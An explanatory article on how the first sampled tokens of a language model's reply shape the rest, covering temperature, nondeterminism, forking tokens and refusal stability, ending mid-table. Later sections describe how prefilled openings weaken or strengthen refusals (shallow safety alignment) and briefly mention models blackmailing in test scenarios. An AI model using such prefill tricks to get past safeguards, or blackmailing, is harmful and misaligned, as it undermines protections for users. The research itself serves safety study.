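# How the first tokens of a language model's response shape the rest: chance, lock-in and recovery

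## How a response is sampled and where chance enters

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude generates its reply one small piece at a time, and chance usually affects which piece comes next.

Suppose someone sends a language model the same harmless request twice, asking for a camping packing list. One response opens with "Here is" and gives the list. The other opens with "I'm sorry" and might continue with a refusal, an unprompted apology, or a good packing list. The question is how much the rest of the second response depends on its first two or three words.

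### From scores to a drawn token

A language model generates a response in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, puts a typical vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, the model processes the instructions, the request and whatever it has generated so far, then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, the decoder, uses these scores to select one token.

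Take a toy case with only three candidates for the first token: "Here" with a score of 2, "Sure" with a score of 1, and "I", the start of an apology, with a score of 0. (A real "I" might just as well begin "I can help with that". Here every "I" leads to an apology.) A formula called the softmax turns scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the result. At T = 1 the three exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 11.11. The apology's share is 1 / 11.11, or 9.0%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the apology shrinks to 1 / 62.99. A temperature of 2 halves the scores instead, and the apology gets 1 / 5.37.

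| Temperature | "Here" | "Sure" | "I" (apology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The model's scores are the same in every row. The decoder's setting alone changes the probability of the apology by a factor of almost twelve.

Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal describe it as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, "Here" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.665, "Sure" runs from there to 0.910, and "I" has the rest. A random number generator produces a number, and the decoder picks the token whose stretch contains it. A draw of 0.95 gives "I", which begins the apology. At temperature 0.5, the same draw gives "Sure", because the stretch for "I" now begins at 0.984. Over a thousand runs at temperature 1, about ninety would open with the apology. If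 the runs were grouped in pairs, about 12% of the pairs would have one "Here" and one "I". An ordinary draw can therefore produce the packing-list case without any fault in the system.

The random number generator is a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed, model, text and computing conditions produce the same response every time. Chance here mostly means that the user doesn't control which number comes up.

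Many decoders also remove unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p truncation, also known as nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. In the toy case at temperature 1, "Here" and "Sure" together hold 91.0%, so a top-p of 0.9 removes the apology and leaves "Here" at 73% and "Sure" at 27%, while a top-p of 0.95 keeps all three. The same truncation setting can exclude an unlucky opening at one temperature and allow it at another. At temperature 2, the first two tokens hold only 81%, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps the apology, at 18.6%.

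Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. It is the limit of the formula as T approaches zero, and most software uses it when the temperature is set to 0. The toy model would then open with "Here" every time.

Users can't always ask for that. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for the company's Ruby software library, gives a default temperature of 1.0 and a range from 0 to 1. But Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message in which a GPT-5 model rejects any temperature other than 1. With such models, the provider controls the decoder's settings and the variation they produce.

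### Each token becomes input for the next

Once the decoder has taken a token, it appends the token to the text, and the model computes its next scores from the longer text. In Hydari and Iqbal's notation, if cₙ is the context at step n and oₙ is the token taken there, then

cₙ₊₁ = cₙ ‖ oₙ

where ‖ means "followed by". Ordinary generation has no step that goes back and deletes oₙ. After "I'm sorry" the model may still produce a packing list, but the apology stays in the text from which it computes every later token.

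The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it. An unlikely first token lowers that product once, but every later probability is calculated with that token as given, whether its own probability was 66% or 2%. A small accident could therefore have large consequences. If the model happens to start with an unlikely apology, it scores the second token from a text that begins with an apology, and nothing in that text shows that the apology was unlikely.

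In a standard model with fixed weights, the tokens so far determine the model's internal state, and that state determines the scores. Chance enters only when the decoder picks a token, so two runs of the same prompt are identical until they first draw different tokens. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes this point with a guessing game. A model is told to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only "DONE". Everything runs at temperature 0 until a final question asks for the number, and only that answer is sampled. If repeated games then give different numbers, the model cannot have chosen those different numbers beforehand, because the games were identical up to the last answer.

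The same reasoning applies to the packing list. If the two runs began from the same text, with no hidden reasoning in between, the model was in the same state when it drew the first token of each. Any later difference between the runs comes from the draws, so before the first draw the apologetic run was no more likely than the other to end in a refusal.

The effect of a different token depends on how the text is used. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support system whose model writes commands for other software to carry out. If the model generates a command to look up an order, the software looks it up, but with a few different tokens the case goes to a human instead. They constructed the example to show how a token can lead to an action, so it doesn't show how often a single draw has such a large effect.

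### Why runs can differ at temperature 0

On real servers, the same request often produces different responses even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw and so should produce the same response every time. Anthropic warns users of its library that even a temperature of 0.0 won't make results fully deterministic.

In September 2025 Horace He argued, in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, that the main cause is the changing size of the batches in which a server processes many users' requests together. A more common explanation is that parallel processors finish their sums in an unpredictable order. The order of addition matters because computers store numbers with limited precision. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Batch size changes how the hardware splits up its sums, so the number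 of other people using the service at that moment can alter the last digits of the scores behind one person's response.

Horace He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a large open model, Qwen3-235B. He got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When he switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

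Differences this small can only change a greedy choice when the two leading tokens have almost equal scores. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, over 32,640 next-token predictions, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%, and in every one of them the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart. *MarginGate* (2026) also found that such flips are rare and occur at near-ties. With a coarser number format that many deployed systems use, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found disturbances eight times as large, but 99.9% of them still moved the gap between the top two scores by no more than 0.375. In the toy case, "Here" leads "Sure" by 1 and the apology by 2, so rounding would be very unlikely to change the choice.

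Rare flips add up over a long response. If they occurred independently at a rate of 0.19% per token, about 61% of 500-token responses would contain at least one. This helps explain how He could get 80 different texts and suggests why they all began alike. Numerical variation is likely to change a token somewhere in a long response, but it is unlikely to change the first one unless the top candidates for that token are nearly tied. Most of the chance variation in openings should therefore come from sampling.

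The effect can change the results of long chains of computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy varied between combinations, and it varied more for models trained to reason at length. Using 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated the variation.

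### Hidden reasoning and the visible answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning before its visible answer, and many products hide some or all of that chain. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the chain's tokens are sampled like any others. The model's first token is therefore a reasoning token, and the opening of the answer, such as "Here" or "I'm sorry", comes much later. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on and a total limit of 256 tokens. The reasoning averaged 256 tokens and the answers averaged zero, because the runs hit the limit before producing an answer.

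Reasoning is no longer always optional, either. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users can't disable thinking on that model.

The two first tokens also tend to be different words. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that three small reasoning models mostly began their chains with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First" on school-level math problems. None of these is an apology or a refusal, but the choice among them affects how long the reasoning runs.

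With a chain in front, the chance of an apology in the visible answer becomes an average over all the chains that the model might have produced:

P(apology | request) = Σᵣ P(r | request) × P(apology | request, r)

where r stands for one possible chain. Imagine that 91% of chains end in a plan to help, after which an apology is practically impossible, and that the other 9% end in a plan to refuse, after which it is practically certain. From outside, this model looks just like the toy model at temperature 1, with an apology in 9% of runs. But the draw at the first visible token now decides next to nothing, because the luck came earlier, somewhere in the chain. A user who sees "I'm sorry" can't tell which of the two happened.

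### The claim in four premises

The worry that a model starts off wrong by accident and is then stuck rests on four premises, and some could hold while others fail. For instance, the opening might vary a great deal but affect only the tone.

An experimenter can test the effect of an opening by writing it in and letting the model continue from it, which is known as a forced opening or a prefill. For a model without hidden reasoning, a forced "I'm sorry" leaves the same context as one that came up by chance, so the continuations follow the same distribution. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to run a thousand samples to collect ninety apologies. Pooling responses to many different requests and comparing the apologetic ones with the rest gives much weaker evidence, because the requests that attract apologies are probably awkward ones that might turn out badly whatever the first word. Hidden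 reasoning creates a similar problem, since the reasoning that led to the apology may also have determined what comes after it.

The toy arithmetic does not establish even the first premise, because a real model might give "Here" a probability of 99.99%. There is direct evidence that responses to harmful requests vary. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) found that, at temperature 1, the verdict on whether a model had refused changed between seeds for 12% to 24% of prompts. This finding may not apply to requests for a packing list.

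1. Openings vary by chance: the same request under the same settings gets different openings in different runs. Repeated runs of ordinary requests that nearly always opened the same way would count against this.
2. Changing the opening changes the outcome, such as whether the user gets help or a correct answer. It would count against this if continuations from a forced "Here is" and a forced "I'm sorry" ended in a useful answer equally often.
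3. The influence persists through the rest of the response. Evidence against it would be a difference between the two sets of continuations that faded away within a sentence or two.
4. The model does not recover, meaning that a response with a bad opening seldom gets back to a good outcome. Runs that regularly apologized, or started on a wrong answer, and then went on to give the right one would count against it.

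## What it means for an opening to lock in a trajectory

Whether an opening changes the outcome, how long its influence lasts and whether the model recovers are all questions about what follows one opening compared with another. For a given prompt, the effect of an opening is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(outcome | prompt, opening A) − P(outcome | prompt, opening B)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model fails to produce a usable packing list in 80% of the runs that open with an apology and in 10% of all other runs. The effect of the apology on failure is then 70 percentage points. Forced openings let an experimenter estimate both probabilities.

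People use "lock-in" for claims of different strengths. The weakest is that an opening shifts the odds of something later in the text. For example, if a model asked for a packing list opens with an apology, its second sentence may be more likely to mention a limitation. If that difference is gone by the third sentence, the user still gets the same list. A stronger claim is that the difference stays large throughout the response.

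The strongest claim, full lock-in, requires both a large difference in failure rates between openings and a very low rate of escape after the bad one. The difference alone doesn't establish how often the model escapes. If runs that open with an apology fail 80% of the time and other runs fail 10% of the time, the difference is 70 points, but one apologetic run in five still succeeds. If the rates are 99% and 29%, the difference is again 70 points, but only one apologetic run in a hundred succeeds.

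### How much an unlucky opening can explain

Even a large effect may account for only some of a model's failures. With the toy model's 9% chance of an apology, and failure rates of 80% after an apology and 10% otherwise, 90 out of 1,000 runs open with an apology and 72 of those fail. Of the other 910, 91 fail. That makes 163 failures, a total rate of 16.3%, and 72 of them, or 44%, follow an apology.

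Of the 90 runs that opened with an apology, 72 failed, but 9 of the 90 (10%) would have failed without it. Preventing every apology would therefore eliminate 63 of the 163 failures in 1,000 runs, or 39%, leaving 100.

Another way to put it is to ask how much of the variation between runs comes from the opening. Score each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The variance of such a score is p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate:

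total variance = 0.163 × 0.837 = 0.1364

The part that comes from the opening is the variance between the two groups of runs:

variance between openings = 0.09 × 0.91 × (0.80 − 0.10)² = 0.0401

Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.29, so the opening explains about 29% of the variance in failure and the draws after it explain the other 71%.

That share depends heavily on how often the bad opening occurs. If the model apologized in 1% of runs, with the same failure rates, the opening would explain only 5% of the variance. At 50%, it would explain about half. A rare apology is just as bad for the user who gets it, but it would barely affect the model's average performance.

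### Cause or symptom

With a single fixed prompt and a model without hidden reasoning, all runs are identical until the first draw, as in Shkolnikov's guessing game. The apology therefore can't be just a symptom of a failure that was already going to happen, because no earlier difference between the runs could have produced it. The draw is like the coin toss in a randomized trial, which assigns patients to a treatment regardless of how ill they are.

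For the same reason, a forced apology can stand in for a sampled one, provided the forced text splits into the same tokens.

The argument fails when different prompts are pooled. Imagine 1,000 easy requests and 1,000 hard ones, each sent once. The model opens with an apology on 2% of the easy requests and 40% of the hard ones. It fails on 5% of the easy requests and 60% of the hard ones, whatever the opening. The pool then contains 420 apologetic responses, 20 to easy requests with 1 failure and 400 to hard requests with 240 failures, for a failure rate of 57%. The other 1,580 responses include 409 failures, or 26%. The apology seems to raise the failure rate by 31 points, although it has no effect within either group. First-token probabilities could predict refusals across a set of requests in the same way, whether or not the token has any effect.

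The opposite mistake, which Shkolnikov calls selection misattribution, is to treat a sampled output as evidence of what the model favored. When the toy model opens with an apology at temperature 1, "Here" still has the highest score.

Forced openings also have a limitation, because an experimenter can choose words that the model would almost never sample. An opening with a probability of one in a million might lead to failure every time and still add at most one failure per million ordinary runs. Measuring the harm from bad luck therefore requires multiplying an opening's effect by its probability.

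Unnatural text can also make effects look too small. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared ways of replacing sentences inside the reasoning of models in scenarios where they might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from another model or taken from the same model in another context changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. The model often ignored them or soon wrote something that overrode them. Replacements the model itself sampled at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they reduced the rate by 100%. These edits came in the middle of a chain of reasoning, so the result may not carry over to openings. But if a forced apology has little effect on the rest of a response, that could be because the apology was out of place, and one the model sampled itself might have had a larger effect.

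### Forking tokens

A draw later in the response could also decide the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues searched entire responses from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, for forking tokens. These are tokens whose replacement by another probable token greatly changes the distribution of outcomes. The replacement has to be probable because inserting an improbable word, such as "coconut", would change almost any story.

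Their method starts from one response produced by greedy decoding, the base path. At each position t they took every token w to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, put it in place of the original and sampled 30 continuations. A second model then read off the final answer of each. This gives an outcome distribution for each candidate token, oₜ,w, and an average for the position:

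oₜ = Σ_w p(w | tokens before t) × oₜ,w

If oₜ stays flat along the response, the tokens on that path hardly affect the answer. A sudden jump in oₜ marks a fork. Analyzing each question took about a million tokens, so the study covered only about 30 questions per task.

One question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until token 34, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At that token the base path named Mia Sara, born on June 19, 1967, and from then on nearly all continuations gave her as the answer. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at that position produced a completely different set of answers. Other forks occurred at tokens with no obvious importance, such as an opening bracket where the model might have written "by".

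Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to count the questions with at least one abrupt change along the base path. They also estimated "survival", the chance of sampling through to the end without drawing a token that would have shifted the outcome distribution past a set threshold. With two possible answers, that threshold is a shift of about 42 percentage points.

| Task | Questions with an abrupt change | Mean survival |
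|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 20% |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8k (school math) | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA (linking several facts) | 32% | 26% |
| StoryCloze (short stories) | 7% | 27% |

CoinFlip has no abrupt changes, but its survival rate is only 20%. The two figures can differ because the change test covers only the path the model took, whereas survival also counts unlikely alternatives it could have taken.

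The position of the forks matters more for openings. LastLetter was the only task where many changes came early. In HotpotQA, GSM8k and AQuA, most came in the middle, during the reasoning steps, and several tasks had a cluster near the end. On these tasks, the first tokens had no special influence on the answer.

With 30 samples, some of the apparent jumps will be noise, because the estimate for an outcome with a true probability of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in *Forking Fast* with 200 samples at each step on 100 multiple-choice questions, and with 1,000 samples on two of them. As the samples increased, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, apart from sharp changes at a few forking points. Most of the jitter had come from sampling, not from sensitivity to individual tokens. Because most tokens have little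 effect, the 2024 suggestion that models are "often just a single token away" from a very different answer looks too broad, although the study used only two small models, of 8 billion parameters each.

Finding a fork requires comparing the continuations. Looking for places where the next token is uncertain takes less compute, but *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that this often picks out harmless choices, such as the one between "company" and "company's". The next word can be uncertain even when the meaning is settled.

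The first token can also be a fork. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a math problem in which a small Llama model started its solution with "The" and then left out the 24-week duration. After an intervention that weakened the model's bias toward common words, it started with "Each", included the duration and got the right answer. But the intervention stayed on for the rest of the solution, so the example doesn't prove that the first word made the difference, and the paper calls it illustrative.

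### Critical windows

A fork may also span several tokens. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) give a general theory of critical windows, short stretches of generation in which a property of the output is decided. In their basic experiment, they cut the end off a finished response that has some property and let the model write it again. If the cut is small, the property nearly always returns. If it removes the whole response, the property returns only as often as in a fresh run. A critical window is the stretch over which the property's chance of returning moves between these two levels.

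The theory sorts the responses a model could give into groups, such as refusals and helpful answers, and asks how far their openings overlap. A toy calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 9% of fresh runs end in refusal, and that 90% of refusals but only 1% of helpful answers open with "I'm sorry". The chance of a refusal after "I'm sorry" is then

(0.09 × 0.90) / (0.09 × 0.90 + 0.91 × 0.01) = 90%

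If 20% of helpful answers also opened that way, the chance would be 31%. The refusals are the same in both cases, but many helpful answers now start with an apology too, so an apology is only weak evidence of a refusal. Refusals and helpful answers are sets of finished texts in this calculation, which doesn't require a hidden decision to refuse.

Li and colleagues state the general result in terms of total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Let the starting group be the responses that the experimenter cuts, and the target group a larger group that contains them (or the same group again). Suppose that at some cut the remaining text of the starting group is within a distance ε of the target group's, while the target group is at least 1 − ε² away from everything else. The regenerated responses then differ from the target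 group by at most

ε × (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

where W is the probability of responses outside the target group divided by the probability of those inside. To apply this to refusals that stay refusals, take refusals as both groups. With 9% refusals, W is about 10. At ε = 0.01 the bound is about 8 percentage points, so at least 92% of the regenerated responses should still be refusals. But the theorem needs the openings of refusals and helpful answers to overlap by no more than 0.01%, which is a demanding condition.

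The theory covers jailbreaks, for example, which are prompts or manipulations that get a model to produce harmful output. If safe responses always begin with some form of refusal, the window falls on the first few tokens. Experiments would have to show how closely real models meet that assumption. The same reasoning suggests training the model on responses that start badly and are then corrected, which increases the overlap and makes the opening less decisive.

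In a controlled test, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complete sentences such as "The (Pirate/Ninja) jumped across the ship." As the theory predicted, the probability of returning to the original answer jumped at the first letters that identified the chosen word. They then took responses to 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks, cut them at several points, and regenerated the rest 100 times from each cut. They counted a window wherever the probability jumped by more than 50 percentage points between neighboring cuts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, windows appeared in 42.2% of Llama's responses, 30.2% of Phi-3's and 16.6% of Qwen-2.5's.

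Responses with windows were also less accurate, by 73 percentage points for Llama on easy science questions but only 3 for Qwen on algebra. This comparison pools different questions, so it doesn't show that the windows caused the errors. Hard questions could well cause both the wavering and the wrong answers.

### When an answer settles before it appears

A model may also favor an answer long before it writes one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, offer an exact way of timing this for questions with a small set of possible answers. At each point in the response they compute the probability that the model would continue immediately with a phrase that means "yes", and the same for "no". The difference of the logarithms is

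δ = log P(yes | text so far) − log P(no | text so far)

A δ of 2 means that "yes" gets 88% of the probability the two answers share. The commitment time is the first point, before the answer is readable, at which the eventual answer is ahead by at least 2 and stays ahead from then on. Zhang and colleagues use "lead" to mean the number of tokens from the commitment time to the readable answer.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct filled in a five-line template to decide whether the sum of four numbers is even. The verdict became readable after 43 tokens on average, but the model's preference had settled a mean of 17 tokens earlier, typically around token 26, after changing sides about four times. When the question was which of two sums is larger, the verdict became readable after about 37 tokens and the preference settled 31 tokens before that, very near the start. The preference also settled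 early for eight wrong answers in that task, so the measure tracks the answer the model is going to give, whether or not it is correct.

The commitment time isn't the same as the point at which the outcome becomes certain, because δ describes the answer the model would give if it had to answer now, before doing the remaining sums. The model eventually got every even-or-odd question right, so the final answer may have been predictable from the first token, even while δ was still changing sides. An early commitment time also doesn't show that the opening caused the answer. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to push δ one way or the other. The favored answer changed in at most 1.6% of cases, and the generated answers didn't change at all.

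They also identify a problem with using greedy decoding to look for lock-in. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so if an experimenter cuts a greedy response at any point and continues it greedily, the model will reproduce the rest of the response. Getting the same answer from every cut point therefore doesn't show that the opening had locked in the answer. The toy model would open with "Here" every time under this test whether "Here" had a probability of 51% or 99.9%. The forking experiments avoid the problem because they use greedy decoding only for the base path and sample the continuations.

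### Does the prompt settle the outcome?

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models may decide what to say as they go. A person who means to say "Billy woke up in a hotel" but says "hole" by mistake is unlikely to change the story to fit, but a language model might. The researchers add that a hidden chain of reasoning could affect this.

The opposite view is that the prompt largely settles the outcome and sampling mostly affects the wording. Their own data give this view some support. Averaged over the seven tasks, only 29% of questions had an abrupt change. In most of the others, the model stayed confident in one answer throughout, so its answers would be much the same whichever probable opening was sampled. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) found a clear correlation between a model's uncertainty at a given token and how easily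 it could be steered by controlling its activations. That would fit a mixed picture, in which the outcome is open at some points and settled at others.

An average failure rate can't decide between the two views. A rate of 16.3% over 1,000 prompts could mean that 163 prompts always fail and the rest never do, in which case luck plays no part. It could also mean that every prompt fails 16.3% of the time. Telling these apart takes repeated runs of each prompt, followed by repeated continuations from each of its probable openings. The variance in the outcome then splits into three parts:

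total variance = variance between prompts + variance between openings of the same prompt + variance between runs with the same prompt and opening

If the prompt settles the outcome, nearly all of the variance is between prompts. In the pool of easy and hard requests above, the prompts explain 34% of the variance, the openings explain none, and later draws explain the other 66%. The outcome there depends heavily on chance, but not on the opening. If unlucky openings were responsible, the openings would explain a large share of the variance, but telling whether the model is stuck would still require knowing how often it escapes a bad opening.

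## Refusing openings

Refusals suit these questions because models tend to start them with the same few phrases. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, sent 100 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, under greedy decoding. The model refused 91 of them, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". An experimenter can therefore force a typical refusing opening and count how often the response goes on to refuse.

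### How often chance changes the verdict

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer hedged with warnings, or full compliance. A prompt "flipped" at a given temperature if its five responses didn't all get the same label.

| Model | Prompts that flipped at temperature 0 | Prompts that flipped at temperature 1 | Responses outside the prompt's most common label at temperature 1 |
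|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 6.8% |

The flip rate makes refusals look less stable than they are, because a prompt counts as flipped if just one of its five responses gets a different label. If every response had an independent 10% chance of getting a different label, 41% of prompts would flip. The last column, derived from the stability scores Larsen reports, is closer to what a single user would experience. At temperature 1, between 4% and 7% of responses got a label other than the usual one for that request.

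Some of the flips at temperature 0 come from the rounding differences described earlier, and others come from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the prompts, but the judge labeled the identical responses differently for 9 of them. This is probably in part because the judge was sampling at temperature 1. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. Llama had only 1 such case in 643.

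The definition of a refusal matters even more. Pooled over all temperatures, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped. That figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4%, less than half the original, if they count as refusals.

Larsen also sorted the prompts by keyword, a rough method, and found that responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of these 112 prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable. Chance seems to matter most where training has left it unclear what the model should refuse.

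While developing a way to keep refusals stable at high temperatures, Howard and colleagues measured how consistently models refuse prompts they have already refused once. They gave seven models 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmless, and kept those that each model refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten responses to each of these prompts and counted the refusals. A response counted as a refusal if at least two of three judge models classified it as one, and incoherent text did not count.

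At temperature 2, the models kept 91.9% of their greedy refusals on average, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across models and prompt sets. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws. But temperature 2 is far above ordinary settings. Howard and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B kept 98.5% to 99.7% of its refusals at temperature 1, depending on the prompt set.

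Larsen tested the same Llama model at the same temperature and found 7.4% of responses outside the usual label, while Howard and colleagues found at most 1.5% of refusals lost. The two figures are compatible because Howard and colleagues left out the borderline prompts that the model doesn't refuse under greedy decoding, had no separate category for partial answers, and removed unlikely tokens before sampling, which Larsen did not do.

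The wording of a refusal varies much more than the decision to refuse. At temperature 2, 43% of Qwen2.5's responses to prompts it normally refused departed from the greedy wording within four tokens. About half of these, or roughly 21% of all responses, no longer matched any opening on a list of known refusal phrases. Yet the model lost only 6.6% of its refusals on the same prompts, so at least two-thirds of the responses without a listed opening must still have been refusals. In the main experiment, most refusals that the list missed started with a deflection, pushback or an unlisted phrase, and only 4.3% of them began by complying and then declined.

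Howard and colleagues could also predict a greedy refusal before the model had generated anything. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. Given one prompt that the model refuses and one that it doesn't, the classifier scores the refused one higher more than 99% of the time in all seven models. This suggests that the tendency to refuse is already present in the model's state before it writes "I'm sorry".

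For clearly harmful requests, then, the prompt determines most refusals, and random sampling changes a few percent of responses at ordinary temperatures. But Larsen's prompts were all harmful, and Howard and colleagues measured how often chance breaks a refusal. Neither result shows how often chance makes a model refuse a request it normally helps with, such as one for a packing list.

### How a few words can produce a refusal

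The best-known evidence that a refusing opening affects what follows comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). Qi and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, both now several generations old. Each has a base version, trained only to continue text, and a chat version with safety training. They gave the base models 330 harmful instructions, started each response with a refusal and let the model continue. GPT-4 then judged whether the output was harmful.

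| Forced opening | Harmful outputs, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful outputs, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting Llama's response with "I apologize" cut its rate of harmful output by about four-fifths, and extending the opening to "I apologize, but I cannot" nearly eliminated it. The longer opening probably works better because people apologize for many reasons and often go on to help, but are unlikely to help after adding "but I cannot".

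These base models had no safety training, so they can't have been following a rule about harmful requests. Qi and colleagues point out that it is a natural pattern in language for a refusal to be followed by no help, and a model would already learn this from ordinary text. "I apologize, but I cannot" is strong evidence of a refusal if very few helpful texts start that way, as in the earlier calculation about overlapping openings.

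The table overstates how well the base models refused, because an output can be harmless without being a refusal. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 687 harmful requests. Only 16.9% of its outputs contained a standard refusal phrase, but a judge rated 51.7% as not harmful. Much of the difference was incoherent or repetitive text. Some of the harmless outputs in the experiment by Qi and colleagues may also have been incoherent or repetitive.

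Qi and colleagues then asked whether safety training itself works mainly through the opening. The chat version of Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. To see what training had changed beyond these phrases, they took harmful answers written by another model and compared the chat and base versions at every position in them. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

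D(k) = Σᵥ p_chat(v) × log [p_chat(v) / p_base(v)]

where v runs over the vocabulary and both probabilities are conditional on the instruction and on the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer.

Suppose that at the first position the chat model gives 96% to a refusing token and 4% to anything else, while the base model gives 5% and 95%. The divergence is then 2.71. If at a later position the models differ only in that the chat model gives some word 60% and the base model gives it 55%, the divergence is 0.005. For both pairs of models, the measured divergence was likewise high at the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained chat model predicted the next words much as the base model did.

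Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to how such models are trained. In one stage, the model imitates responses written by people, who don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In another, the model receives rewards for its own responses. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever generates a harmful beginning, so the training has little chance to correct what comes after one. As a result, an opening that starts to comply makes a refusal less likely.

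More recent work supports the importance of the first few tokens. Chawla and colleagues mixed the predictions of a small safety-trained model into those of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B for only the first six tokens of each response, then let the base model continue alone. On 520 harmful requests, the share of outputs that a judge rated as not harmful rose from 52.5% to 98.3%. Their method also used a judge to pick the safest of three candidate responses, but this does not seem to explain the gain, because refusal rates were about the same or slightly higher without that judge.

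A refusing opening doesn't stop every model from giving a harmful answer, though. When Chawla and colleagues applied the same method to DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model trained to solve math problems, it opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Extending the mixing to 20 tokens reduced this behavior but didn't eliminate it. They suggest that the model's math training contained nothing about what should follow a sentence like "I cannot help with that". If so, a refusing opening influences the rest of a response because of the texts a model has learned from, and a model with different training may still give the harmful answer.

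### Forced refusals of harmless requests

An opening like "I cannot" may affect a harmful request differently from a harmless one, such as a request for a packing list. Chawla and colleagues tested both kinds. As a comparison for their own method, they forced the base Llama-3.1-8B to begin each response with "I cannot comply with that request because" and let it continue.

| Set of requests | Refusal rate, no forced opening | Refusal rate, forced opening |
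|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful) | 17.5% | 97.7% |
| HarmBench-Standard (harmful) | 15.0% | 82.0% |
| Sorry-Bench (harmful) | 10.9% | 63.0% |
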